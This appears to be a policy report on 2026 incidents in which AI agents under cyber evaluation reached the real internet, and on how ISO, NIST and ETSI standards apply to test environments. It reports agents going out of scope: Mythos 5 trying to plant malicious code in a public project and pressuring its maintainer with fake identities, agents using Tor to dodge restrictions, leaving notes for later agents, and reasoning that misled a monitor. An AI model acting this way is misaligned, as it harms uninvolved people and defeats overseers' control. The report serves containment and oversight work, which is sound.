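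Written limits can become less effective during long runs. In replays of the Mythos 5 run, a reminder of the scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it came just before the next action, but only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. The attack was already under way in these replays, so an instruction at the start may work better. Still, evaluators could repeat the limits during a run.

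Monitoring has to work even when the agent's own explanations are misleading. Anthropic tested the Mythos 5 run with an existing monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The practices require monitoring of the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity, which would help if a network alarm alone can end the run. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents, but it built them after the first three were discovered.

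### The limits of a private commitment

The practices do not specify an outside auditor or a penalty. Anthropic can withhold unreleased models from a careless partner, which matters to a company whose business is testing them. But Anthropic depends on these tests to prepare its releases, so strict enforcement could delay its own products. It can also change the practices at any time. ISO/IEC 27001, by contrast, includes supplier controls that an independent auditor can check.

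The practices also apply only to Anthropic's partners, while an evaluator may serve several developers. In The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Irregular attributes the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and declines to say whether other clients were affected. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes a company statement that OpenAI's case also involved a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Google's case became public about six weeks later. Anthropic's practices do not require an evaluator that discovers a fault to warn its other customers.

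Outsiders can check little of what Irregular has done since. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that Irregular's account includes no dates, no names of the people responsible for the fixes and no criteria for verifying them. Irregular promised a white paper on safe testing but gave no publication date at the time.

Anthropic agreed to an outside investigation by METR. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. As of early December 2026, METR had not published its findings.

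METR's other work for Anthropic shows how much such arrangements depend on the company's consent. Anthropic could veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing. It redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) extensively, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and state its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check those conclusions against the missing evidence. A regulator with the power to demand records might also have to keep trade secrets out of a public report, but it would not need the company's permission to investigate.

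## The UK AI Security Institute's incident and its rebuilt test environment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, normally ran its cyber tests in an environment it had deliberately connected to the internet. In late July 2026, agents in one of these tests used the connection against people and organisations that had no part in the test.

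### An open connection

The test compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent works through many steps to reach a protected piece of data. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

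None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other infrastructure, as intended, but it did not protect outsiders, because AISI let traffic through to the public internet. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges, where agents practise attacks with the developers' classifiers switched off.

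AISI wanted agents to have what a capable human attacker would have, and to be able to download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. If its approval had expired whenever a stronger model arrived, AISI would have had to reassess the risk each time.

The instructions were also incomplete. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks in scope and some systems that were out of scope. Pinsent Masons notes that it did not tell the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. AISI had not thought such prohibitions clearly necessary for models with alignment training. But a partial list of forbidden systems leaves the rest of the internet open to interpretation, which a complete list of permitted targets would avoid. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to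 believe that no solution existed within the scope. This explains only part of the behaviour, because agents in other runs went out of scope despite having the instructions they needed.

One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub with directions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Resetting the test machines between runs would not have removed the messages, because they were on an external website.

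### Detection and shutdown

The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July. Its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. An agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The evaluation had no dedicated monitoring, so an agent that used only ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

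AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Later that day it disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. It published its account a week later, after notifying GitHub and working with the site to remove what the agents had left behind and inform the users the agents had contacted.

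### The institute's study of the behaviour

AISI then investigated whether the attack on the software project was a one-off. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness has the model summarise its work from time to time and continue from the summary. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains that the summary in this run misleadingly described real people as simulated, using words such as "persona". The model could therefore carry the mistake into the next stretch of work.

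The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and made the misleading wording neutral. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. The model continued from this edited summary in a simulation with no internet access. With about four statements added, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

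An explicit prohibition worked far better than information from which the model should have inferred it. This supports stating limits as instructions, as Anthropic now asks its partners to do. A harness could also repeat the instruction after every summary. But an agent that ignores a prohibition about one time in eight still needs a barrier that works whether or not it cooperates.

The researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent. The other six models did so in 8 per cent or fewer. When Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to open an email or GitHub account, whereas Opus 5's mostly cited harm or scope. Technical obstacles therefore often stop a model like Mythos 5 in cases where its own restraint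 should.

The low scores are harder to interpret because the newer Anthropic models suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, which may be why they behaved better. In 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence, since Mythos 5 also wrote that its targets were simulated when they were real. All these experiments took place in simulations of hacking exercises, and the researchers relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which they could not verify.

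### The rebuilt environment

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to tightening controls on internet access, monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessing how it designs them. Several of its teams worked on the changes with support from the NCSC. On 1 October, AISI announced that it had finished the first phase of the changes and could resume most of its evaluation work.

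The new environment blocks outbound traffic in two places, inside the sandbox and in the host machine's cloud network. An agent that takes control of its sandbox can switch off the first block, but the second is outside the sandbox and should still work. OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement in August after its agents got out through a permitted service.

AISI also stores resources that agents need on its own systems, so agents no longer have to fetch them from the internet. This removes one of its two reasons for opening the connection. However, if agents can reach the internet through the local store, it becomes the same kind of weak point as OpenAI's package server.

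A live monitor can hold an agent's action until a person has reviewed it. An alarm that only notifies staff leaves the agent free to continue while they investigate, and software that can open accounts and send messages in seconds can do a lot in an hour. But holding actions requires someone to be available to review them, and frequent false alarms would slow a test or lead reviewers to approve without looking. Anthropic found that an agent's written reasoning can mislead a monitor, so it is safer to hold every attempt to contact an unapproved address, whatever the agent writes.

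Automatic checks now take place before each run. In August AISI had also promised to check that tasks are correctly specified and that the agent can solve them by the intended route, which addresses the faulty prompts. Neither kind of check determines whether a test should have internet access. AISI now requires staff to justify that decision each time, and says the new work also covers how it makes decisions about risk.

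Several things remained unfinished in October:

- AISI had cleared most of its evaluation activity to resume, but not all of it.
- It was still scaling up its work on evaluation security, sandboxing and monitoring.
- It was still sharing transcripts with METR for an independent review.
- It was still trying to make its simulations realistic enough to compare models such as GPT-6 Astra fairly with others.

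It had also said in August that it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it might have missed.

### What a test loses without the internet

AISI runs these tests to learn the most a model could do for an attacker. An agent tested without internet access can't look up documentation or download tools as a human attacker does, so it may fail at a step that would not stop it in the real world. The tester would then underestimate the model, and a developer might release it with safeguards that are too weak.

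Testing an agent offline can hide its ability to carry out an attack only if the agent fails to complete that attack. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest cyber range AISI has built. For the strongest models, building a hard enough test may now be a bigger problem than supplying an internet connection.

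Local copies can replace much of what an agent would download, if the tester has predicted what the agent will need, but not services that respond, such as an email provider or a website with real users. A tester can simulate these services, but the agent may notice. Agents can recognise even an ordinary sandbox. In April, AISI described an agent that had worked out from its surroundings and its knowledge of the institute's work that it was in a sandboxed evaluation.

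Removing internet access does more damage to tests of behaviour than to tests of ability. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it has the skill, whether or not it believes the network is real. But if a test is meant to show whether a model will respect limits, the result is ambiguous when the model believes that nothing is real. However, tests of whether an agent will attack strangers are also the least suitable to run on a live network.

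Internet access can also invalidate a test result, because an agent that finds a published solution online hasn't shown whether it could work one out itself. The week before the incident, AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The case for giving agents internet access is weak when they only need tools, but stronger when the ability being tested depends on a live service that the tester cannot copy convincingly. Even then, the tester can often limit the connection to a few addresses whose owners have agreed to take part, and hold requests to any other address for review. Before July, a general wish for realism was enough to justify access, but that reason would justify almost any connection.

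### The cost to smaller evaluators

The AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that controls of this kind burden smaller evaluators most. Much of the cost is fixed, because a tester needs engineers who can secure the network, local copies that stay current, and people to review what the monitor holds, whether it runs ten tests or ten thousand. AISI had help from several teams and a national cyber agency, which a university group or small non-profit lacks, and the first phase still took about two months.

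If strict requirements drove such groups out, testing would be left to developers, a few governments and a few companies. Models would then get fewer independent assessments. Risk could also become more concentrated, as happened when problems in one company's set-up affected tests for several developers.

One answer is to share methods and tools. AISI released a toolkit for sandboxing agents in 2025. In 2026 it added a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of their containers, and an Engineering Playbook that opens parts of its research software to others. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that safety non-profits around the world already use AISI's evaluation tools. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of institutes from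 nine countries and the European Union completed its first guide to good practice in July.

Sharing free software helps groups build a secure environment more than it helps them run one. They still need people to review suspicious actions at night and to decide how the environment is set up. AISI's incident resulted from its choice to leave the internet open, even though it had published its sandboxing toolkit almost a year earlier. Smaller groups would gain more if a larger body also hosted secure environments for them. Requirements could also depend on risk, so that a group testing a public model with its safeguards on would not need everything AISI needs.

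### The rules that applied to a public evaluator

No UK AI statute governed how AISI ran the test. In August the government was only considering a law on pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. AISI has sandboxing guidelines, but these are its own recommendations. As part of a government department, it is also subject to the government's security policies, which mainly protect the state's own information and systems.

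General law still applied. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, but its main offences require a person who knows the access is unauthorised, and AISI's staff learned what the agents were doing only afterwards. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms of service. A website can close accounts for such breaches, but its terms do not cover how testers should secure their networks.

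The developers have more practical influence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, so a developer can attach conditions to access. Anthropic set out such conditions for its testing partners in August. OpenAI planned to review the conditions for stopping a test and how it assesses evaluators' requests for internet access, according to Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026). These conditions can improve security, but they also give companies a say in how a public body examines their products. A developer that disliked an evaluator's findings could cite security to refuse access.

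*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published by AISI, states that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. A law that placed duties only on developers would not have applied directly to this test, because AISI itself had opened the connection and was running the agents.

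## General security standards applied to an AI test environment

Security teams were isolating networks and running hostile code in sealed-off machines long before AI agents existed. The general standards they use include most of the controls that were missing or failed in the 2026 tests. But an organisation that adopts such a standard usually decides which systems it covers, which controls apply and how strict they are, so a tester could follow the standard and still leave the same gaps.

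### The ISO/IEC controls

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the best-known security standard, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), commonly known as ISO/IEC 27001. It covers how an organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls and checks that they work. An annex lists 93 controls, each in about a sentence. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, explains them at length, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022) is an identical national edition of ISO/IEC 27002.

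The most relevant control is 8.31: "Development, testing and production environments should be separated and secured." A production environment is the live system that customers or staff use. The control is meant to protect this system from development and testing, so it covers damage that starts inside a test, but only damage to the organisation's own production environment. The guidance warns that testers may change live files by accident or see confidential data. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Separate Production and Development Environments (SS-08-031)*, a compulsory US state rule, gives a similar reason for separation. Judged by this control alone, OpenAI's July tests did fairly well, because they did not affect the company's customer data or products.

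Under control 8.22, an organisation should divide a large network into separate domains, keep them apart from the public internet, and control any traffic between them at a gateway such as a firewall. A range for hacking tests is an obvious candidate for its own domain. The organisation decides how much traffic the gateway lets through based on an assessment that may also weigh cost and performance.

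Controls 5.19 and 5.20 concern suppliers, which for a developer include an outside evaluator. The two sides should agree on their security requirements in writing so that each understands its obligations. ISO/IEC 27002 suggests terms including an agreed set of controls for each party, incident notification, a right to audit, and regular reports on whether the controls work. Such an agreement would probably have exposed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular if it had described the network as well as the handling of confidential data.

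Control 8.30, on outsourced software development, suggests that the customer give the outside developer a threat model, which describes the attacks to expect. Evaluators could also borrow this idea, but their threat model would have to include the agent itself.

Control 8.34, on protecting systems during audit testing, has limited relevance to hacking evaluations. It covers tests of operational systems and is meant to avoid disrupting the business. The tester and management should agree the scope, prefer read-only access and log what the tester does. In a hacking evaluation the targets are supposed to be fictional, so the tester has no operational system to protect and no owner to consult. If the agent reaches a real system, its owner will not have agreed to the test.

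### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 27001 becomes binding in practice when an organisation seeks a certificate or a customer demands one. An auditor then checks the main clauses and the controls. The main clauses, on matters such as risk assessment and internal audit, are all compulsory, but the organisation picks only the controls its risks call for. It compares its choice with the 93 controls in the annex and writes a Statement of Applicability that justifies what it has included and left out. ISO27001security, a reference website, lists this statement among 14 documents that certification explicitly requires.

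The organisation sets the scope of its certificate and records it in another of these documents. It must consider how its work depends on other organisations, but it may limit the scope to, say, the service its customers buy. The certificate can therefore be valid without covering a research cluster. A developer choosing an evaluator should ask whether the certificate covers the evaluation network, and should also read the Statement of Applicability.

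The scope also shapes the risk assessment. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the organisation must identify risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of "information within the scope". A hacking range contains invented companies and fake data, so an assessor who follows this wording closely could conclude that it needs little protection. The assessment would not cover Hugging Face's servers, because they are outside the scope. The organisation must also identify interested parties and their relevant requirements, which can include legal ones, and it can add controls that the annex lacks. However, it will only use these provisions to protect outsiders if it has first considered the danger to them.

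### The NIST catalogue

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, is almost 500 pages long and more specific. Each control has a code, and many have numbered enhancements that make them stricter. Many controls also have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as which systems are concerned or how often to repeat a check.

Control SC-7 covers the boundary of a system. Its fifth enhancement, SC-7(5), requires organisations to "deny network communications traffic by default and allow network communications traffic by exception". The rule applies to both inbound and outbound traffic and allows only essential, approved connections. SC-7(9) is closer to containment, as it requires an organisation to "detect and deny outgoing communications traffic posing a threat to external systems". SC-7(10) calls for periodic tests of whether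 information can leave the system. NIST wrote it with stolen data in mind, but such a test could also reveal an internet connection left open by mistake.

CA-9 requires the organisation to authorise and document each internal connection, set conditions for ending it, and review whether it is still needed. This covers connections to internal services such as OpenAI's package store, which its agents used to reach the internet. Under SA-9, the organisation must hold outside service providers to its own requirements and monitor whether they comply.

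Like its ISO counterpart, the NIST control on separate test environments, CM-4(1), mainly protects the organisation's operational systems, by requiring changes to be tested separately before they go live. CM-4(2) requires a check after the change that the affected controls still work as intended.

NIST's control SC-44 covers detonation chambers, which are isolated environments where staff can open a suspicious attachment or run an unknown program without endangering anything else. NIST intends them for identifying malicious code quickly, not as long-term environments in which adversaries operate under observation. Although a detonation chamber sounds much like a sandbox for an AI agent, a hacking evaluation, in which a capable attacker may work for many hours, is close to the use that NIST rules out.

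Control SI-4 requires monitoring for attacks and unauthorised connections, and its enhancements cover outbound traffic, alerts and automatic responses. Control CA-8 covers penetration testing, in which skilled people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

These texts are still current. NIST's minor revision in August 2025 added three controls or enhancements and adjusted others, but did not change the wording of those described here.

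### How the catalogue becomes binding

US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53 to their systems, except national security systems, which have their own rules. They rate each system as low, moderate or high impact, according to the damage a security failure could do, and start from a baseline of controls for that level rather than the whole catalogue. They can depart from the baseline if they document why.

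According to NIST Mapper, an unofficial lookup tool, system monitoring (SI-4) is in all three baselines, denial by default (SC-7(5)) is in the moderate and high baselines, and detonation chambers are in none. SC-7(9), which covers outgoing threats to other people's systems, is the enhancement that best describes what went wrong in 2026, but it is also in no baseline and so is optional even for federal agencies.

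Contracts and agency policies also apply the catalogue to organisations outside government. For example, the U.S. Department of Education's *System and Communications Protection Standard* (2023) requires contractors and external service providers, as well as staff, to comply. Companies that hold certain sensitive government information follow a shorter list, SP 800-171, which includes the same rule of denial by default, according to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*. FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use, sets some of the values that the catalogue leaves open. Cloudaware's *SC-7(5) Deny by Default — Allow by Exception (M)(H)* reports that FedRAMP applies denial by default to "any systems" at the moderate and high levels.

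These duties apply to systems that hold government data or provide services to the government. A developer that sells a model to a federal agency has to secure the system that serves the agency. If the developer's research network is separate and holds no government data, the contract's security requirements would normally not cover it, even though the developer tests the same model there.

### Rules of engagement

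Penetration testers attack real systems, and they have long used rules of engagement to stay within agreed limits. NIST's 2008 guide to security testing, SP 800-115, calls for the parties to agree on these rules in a document before the test. The document lists the systems the testers may and may not attack, with their network addresses. It also includes the schedule, the people to contact, and the criteria for halting the test if something goes wrong. The guide is voluntary, but a contract can require it, and SP 800-53 requires agreed rules for any penetration test under its control CA-8.

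These rules would have filled several gaps in the 2026 tests. They would have specified in advance the permitted targets and what should happen if an agent left the agreed range. To list the permitted targets, the testers would also have had to discuss internet access.

However, the document works only if the tester obeys it. A human tester who breaks into the wrong company's systems may lose their job and face prosecution. An agent has no such reason to comply, and in AISI's replays an explicit prohibition did not always stop Mythos 5. Whoever runs an evaluation therefore has to enforce the list of addresses with firewall rules as well as instructions in the prompt.

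### Accreditation of the tester

ISO/IEC 17025 covers the competence and impartiality of testing laboratories. Unlike a security standard, it mainly addresses whether customers can rely on the results. A laboratory must agree with the customer what the test involves, use methods it has validated, keep technical records and have suitable facilities. If its work departs from its procedures or the agreed requirements, it must decide what to do, which can mean halting the test and withholding the report.

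An accreditation body assesses a laboratory for particular kinds of test. Customers, regulators and certification schemes can require accreditation before accepting a laboratory's results. In computer security, laboratories already need accreditation to evaluate products under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme.

ISO/IEC 17025 would cover containment indirectly if it were applied to AI evaluators. An assessor could treat an open internet connection as a threat to the validity of the result, because an agent that gets online can look up solutions. The requirement to agree on the test with the customer would also have given Irregular and Anthropic an occasion to compare their assumptions. But a test that deliberately allows internet access, as AISI's did, could produce valid results even while the agent attacked third parties. To address that risk, the standard would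 need a companion document on containment, and accreditors would need staff who can assess a sandbox's security.

### Three failures and the controls that match them

The table covers one failure from Anthropic's tests and two from OpenAI's. Numbers such as 8.22 refer to ISO/IEC controls, and codes such as SC-7 refer to NIST controls. "Optional" means that the organisation decides whether to apply the control based on its own view of the risk, but under ISO/IEC 27001 it must justify any control it leaves out.

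| Failure | Controls that address it | Compulsory or optional | What an auditor would examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internet path that nobody had checked | 8.22: separate networks<br>5.20: written duties for suppliers<br>SC-7(5): denial by default | 8.22 and 5.20: optional<br>SC-7(5): in the federal baseline for moderate and high impact | The network diagram, the firewall rules and the agreement with the evaluator; ideally, attempts to connect from every machine in the test |
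| A permitted service that became a way out | 8.21: rules for network services<br>CA-9: review of internal connections<br>CA-8: penetration testing<br>SC-7(9): blocking outgoing threats | 8.21 and SC-7(9): optional<br>CA-9: in every federal baseline<br>CA-8: in the high-impact baseline only | The approval for the service, the outside addresses it can reach, and the results of attempts to break out through it |
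| An alert that did not stop the run | 8.16: monitoring and response<br>SI-4: monitoring<br>SI-4(7): automatic response | 8.16 and SI-4(7): optional<br>SI-4: in every federal baseline | Alert records, the written response procedure, and the names of those with authority to end a run |

For a private company without a certificate or a relevant contract, everything in the table is optional.

The value of an audit depends heavily on what the auditor does. Much of the work consists of reading documents, interviewing staff and sampling records, but NIST's assessment guide, SP 800-53A, also provides for testing the mechanisms themselves. Comparing documents would not have revealed the first failure if the network diagram had matched Anthropic's own prompts, which stated that there was no internet access. A connection attempt from the sandbox might also have missed the problem, because three of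 the four models got online by indirect routes.

The third failure could pass an audit. Under SI-4(7), an organisation must notify named responders and take the "least-disruptive actions to terminate suspicious events". NIST counts a request for a human response as one of these actions. OpenAI's alert of 27 June brought in humans, who let the run continue. ISO/IEC 27002 is no stricter. It calls for trained staff, backup arrangements for receiving alerts and a timely response, but lets the organisation decide what the response should be. It also allows monitoring at intervals instead of in real time, depending on the organisation's needs and capabilities.

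### The case that testers ignored existing controls

Many security specialists believe that basic controls would have prevented many of the incidents. This is convincing for the set-up errors. Denial by default is an ordinary rule, and applying it to every machine in Irregular's closed tests would have blocked the accidental connections. It would also have made a difference at AISI, which gave its agents general access to the public internet. Under SC-7(5), someone would have had to approve each connection as essential. They might have approved a few download sites, but it is hard to see how they could have approved the whole internet.

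The package store is a harder case because OpenAI already denied traffic by default and the store was an approved exception. An auditor checking SC-7(5) would have found that rule in place. CA-9 would have required OpenAI to document the store's connections and review the need for them, but agents did need software packages, so the review could well have left the store running.

The check after repairs, CM-4(2), might not have helped either, because the first attempts to connect through the rebuilt store did not reveal the remaining route. A penetration test of the store would have had a better chance of finding it, particularly if the testers had started inside the sandbox with an agent's access. CA-8 provides for such tests, but the organisation chooses which systems to test and how often, so an annual test of the customer-facing product would comply. The control could have helped in July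 only if OpenAI had named its research environment and required a new test before each restart.

The catalogue contains a control for every step of the July escape. Whether those controls would have stopped the agents depends on how OpenAI filled in certain entries. It would have based them on what it believed the agents could do, and its understanding of the threat turned out to be wrong.

### The case that the standards assume someone else

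The opposite argument is that these documents describe a different kind of test, and some of their wording supports it. ISO/IEC 27002 treats development and testing personnel as a possible threat, and its remedies suit employees: separate access rights, prior approval and a second person to review changes. SC-44 is meant for programs that staff run briefly to see whether they are malicious. An AI agent runs inside the sandbox like a program, but it chooses its next step like a tester and can work alongside hundreds of other agents, so neither set of precautions fits it completely.

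The standards also cover threats from inside the network. NIST's enhancement on denial-of-service attacks, SC-5(1), refers to hostile insiders and to outsiders who have taken over a system and use it to attack others. A security team that treated the agent as a hostile insider with expert skills could use many controls already in the catalogue, including process isolation, limited privileges and a second boundary. This is the best answer to the claim that agents need entirely new controls. However, the team would have to expect a hostile insider in every run, whereas most organisations treat one as a rare exception.

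A few controls work less well against an agent. Under SC-7(9), the monitoring system has to detect dangerous traffic, and NIST's examples are floods of requests, forged source addresses and malicious code. Google's Gemini entered two companies' systems with credentials from a public repository. A filter built around NIST's examples would probably have let it through, because a login with a valid password looks like normal use. Denial by default is more dependable for a closed test because it blocks a connection whatever the traffic contains.

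ISO/IEC 27002 advises organisations to establish a baseline of normal behaviour and raise an alarm when something departs from it. Hostile activity is normal in a hacking test, so the baseline has to be defined by network destinations instead of behaviour.

### Harm to people outside the organisation

The standards mention harm to outsiders. NIST's catalogue of security controls lists other organisations and individuals among those it protects, and its control SI-4 requires an organisation to adjust its monitoring when the risk to them changes. A note on suppliers in ISO/IEC 27002 says that a faulty service can lead to attacks on third parties.

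Under both the federal and ISO processes for selecting controls, a test environment may get weak controls because it contains nothing worth stealing, although the danger comes from the agent inside it. Federal agencies rate a system mainly by the harm its failure would do to individuals and to the agency's own operations and assets. They should also consider harm to other organisations, but a test environment full of invented data could easily get a low rating, and the low baseline does not include denying network traffic by default. The ISO process can lead to the same result because it starts from the information within its scope.

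These documents cover two of the eight questions barely or not at all. None has a rule for running a model with reduced safeguards, so the tester has to recognise the extra risk and respond to it. Nor do they guarantee that a company will be told if an agent breaks into its systems. A supplier agreement can oblige the evaluator to notify the developer, but notifying the affected company depends on the tester's own procedures or on other law.

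The choice of security controls would be more reliable if someone other than the tester made it, as happens under FedRAMP for cloud services. A comparable profile for agent tests could cover the evaluation environment, require denial by default whatever data the environment holds, and require a skilled attack on the boundary before the first run and after every repair. It could also require staff to pause a run after a serious alert until a named person has explained the activity. NIST's control overlays for AI follow the same method, adapting its control catalogue to particular uses.

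A developer could already refuse to supply an unreleased model unless the evaluator holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate whose scope names the evaluation network. It could also write the NIST enhancements into the contract and specify the values they leave open. An independent auditor could then check the evaluator against specific terms. Most of the technical rules could come from Anthropic's practices of August 2026.

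## AI standards from ISO, NIST and ETSI

General security standards leave most decisions about a test environment to the tester. ISO, NIST and the European standards body ETSI have also written standards specifically for AI. These can require a developer to test its model, set rules for the quality of the test, or require the tester to secure the environment where the test runs.

The difference matters because a developer can test its models thoroughly in an environment that fails to contain them, as OpenAI did in July. Rules on test quality can add to this danger because they often favour realistic conditions, and AISI gave its agents internet access to make its tests realistic.

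### Frameworks for managing AI risk

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is roughly the AI counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, and sets out the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation manages its AI work. It is voluntary, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. The organisation chooses controls to suit its risks and must justify them.

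The controls include verifying and validating AI systems, using methods and criteria that the organisation defines. The control most relevant to the test environment covers documenting the computing resources that an AI system uses. This documentation might show that a test machine is connected to the internet, but disconnecting it would be a separate step.

ISO/IEC 42001 has an advantage over ISO/IEC 27001 because it requires the organisation to look beyond its own information and assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. An assessment that included the testing phase could identify the danger to outside companies and lead to controls against it. One of the standard's controls also calls for dividing responsibilities between the organisation, its partners and its suppliers, which Anthropic and Irregular needed to do.

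NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which dates from January 2023, is also voluntary. It lists outcomes to aim for under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and each organisation works out how to achieve them. The measure function covers both the duty to test and the quality of tests. Its outcomes include measuring performance in conditions similar to actual use, involving assessors who did not build the system, and evaluating the system's security. Evaluating the system's security is different from protecting outsiders while the evaluation runs.

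In July 2024 NIST added a profile that applies the framework to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The profile warns that existing pre-release tests may be inadequate or may not match real use, which again concerns test quality. *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that NIST still updates, also lists a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework gives fixed answers to the eight questions, because both leave much for each organisation to decide. NIST tells organisations that they may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions from the framework's playbook as apply to them. A developer that wants to know how an evaluator secures its network therefore has to ask for the evaluator's risk assessment and controls.

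### ETSI's baseline requirements

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, is more specific. ETSI adopted it as a European standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. This requirement on national bodies does not oblige companies to follow the standard. The entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated directive or regulation.

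The standard has 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It is meant to protect AI systems from attack. The threats it lists include data poisoning, where an attacker plants malicious material in the training data, and model inversion, where an attacker works out training data from a model's answers. It does not list the threat present in a hacking test, where the agent itself is the attacker.

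Developers must test every model they release as part of a security assessment. System operators, the organisations that run a model in their own infrastructure, must test it before deployment. Both are advised, but not required, to use independent security testers with relevant skills. The developer's duty covers only released models, so it would not have applied to the research prototype behind most of the July breach.

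EN 304 223 requires "dedicated environments for development and model tuning activities". Technical controls must keep these environments separate and limit access to what each user or program needs. This is the standard's closest equivalent to a rule for test environments, but it does not mention testing. The stated reason is that training data from non-public sources should stay in the training and development environments. An assessor could treat a hacking test as part of development and ask for the same separation. Even then, a developer could comply by keeping the test away from the developer's training data while leaving an outgoing connection open.

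Another provision would have been more useful in 2026. If an AI system interacts with other systems, inside or outside the company, the developer and operator must grant it only the permissions it needs to function and assess the risk. A review of permissions could have caught the shared credential that let OpenAI's agents write to the package store. But the provision covers only granted permissions, so it gives no protection when an agent uses a software flaw to gain access that nobody approved.

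Developers must also keep an inventory of their assets, including the connections between those assets. A complete inventory would have shown that the package store connected the sandboxes to the internet. It might also have helped OpenAI in late July, when the company was still finding running copies of the models it wanted to stop.

ETSI did not design the standard for academics who create and test AI systems only for research, meaning systems "which are not going to be deployed". A university group that tests agents may therefore fall outside its scope. A company with an internal prototype is not an academic, but could argue that the same reasoning applies.

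ETSI has also worked on TS 104 033, a document more relevant to test environments, which was to set essential requirements for the "execution environment" that hosts AI applications. Cadzow (2025) listed it among ETSI's active projects in a presentation of its work on AI security. Such requirements could include control of outgoing traffic, although security standards for hosting usually concentrate on protecting the application and its data.

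### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance, adapted from the standard baselines. An overlay for agent tests could eventually settle in advance much of what NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, leaves to the tester.

In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing five overlays, covering generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, several agents working together, and AI developers. NIST intended to issue the first public draft early in the US government's 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, and then work through the uses one at a time. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive AI as a discussion draft, before any full public draft. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence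 Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, lists nothing newer. Both agent overlays are still proposals with no due date.

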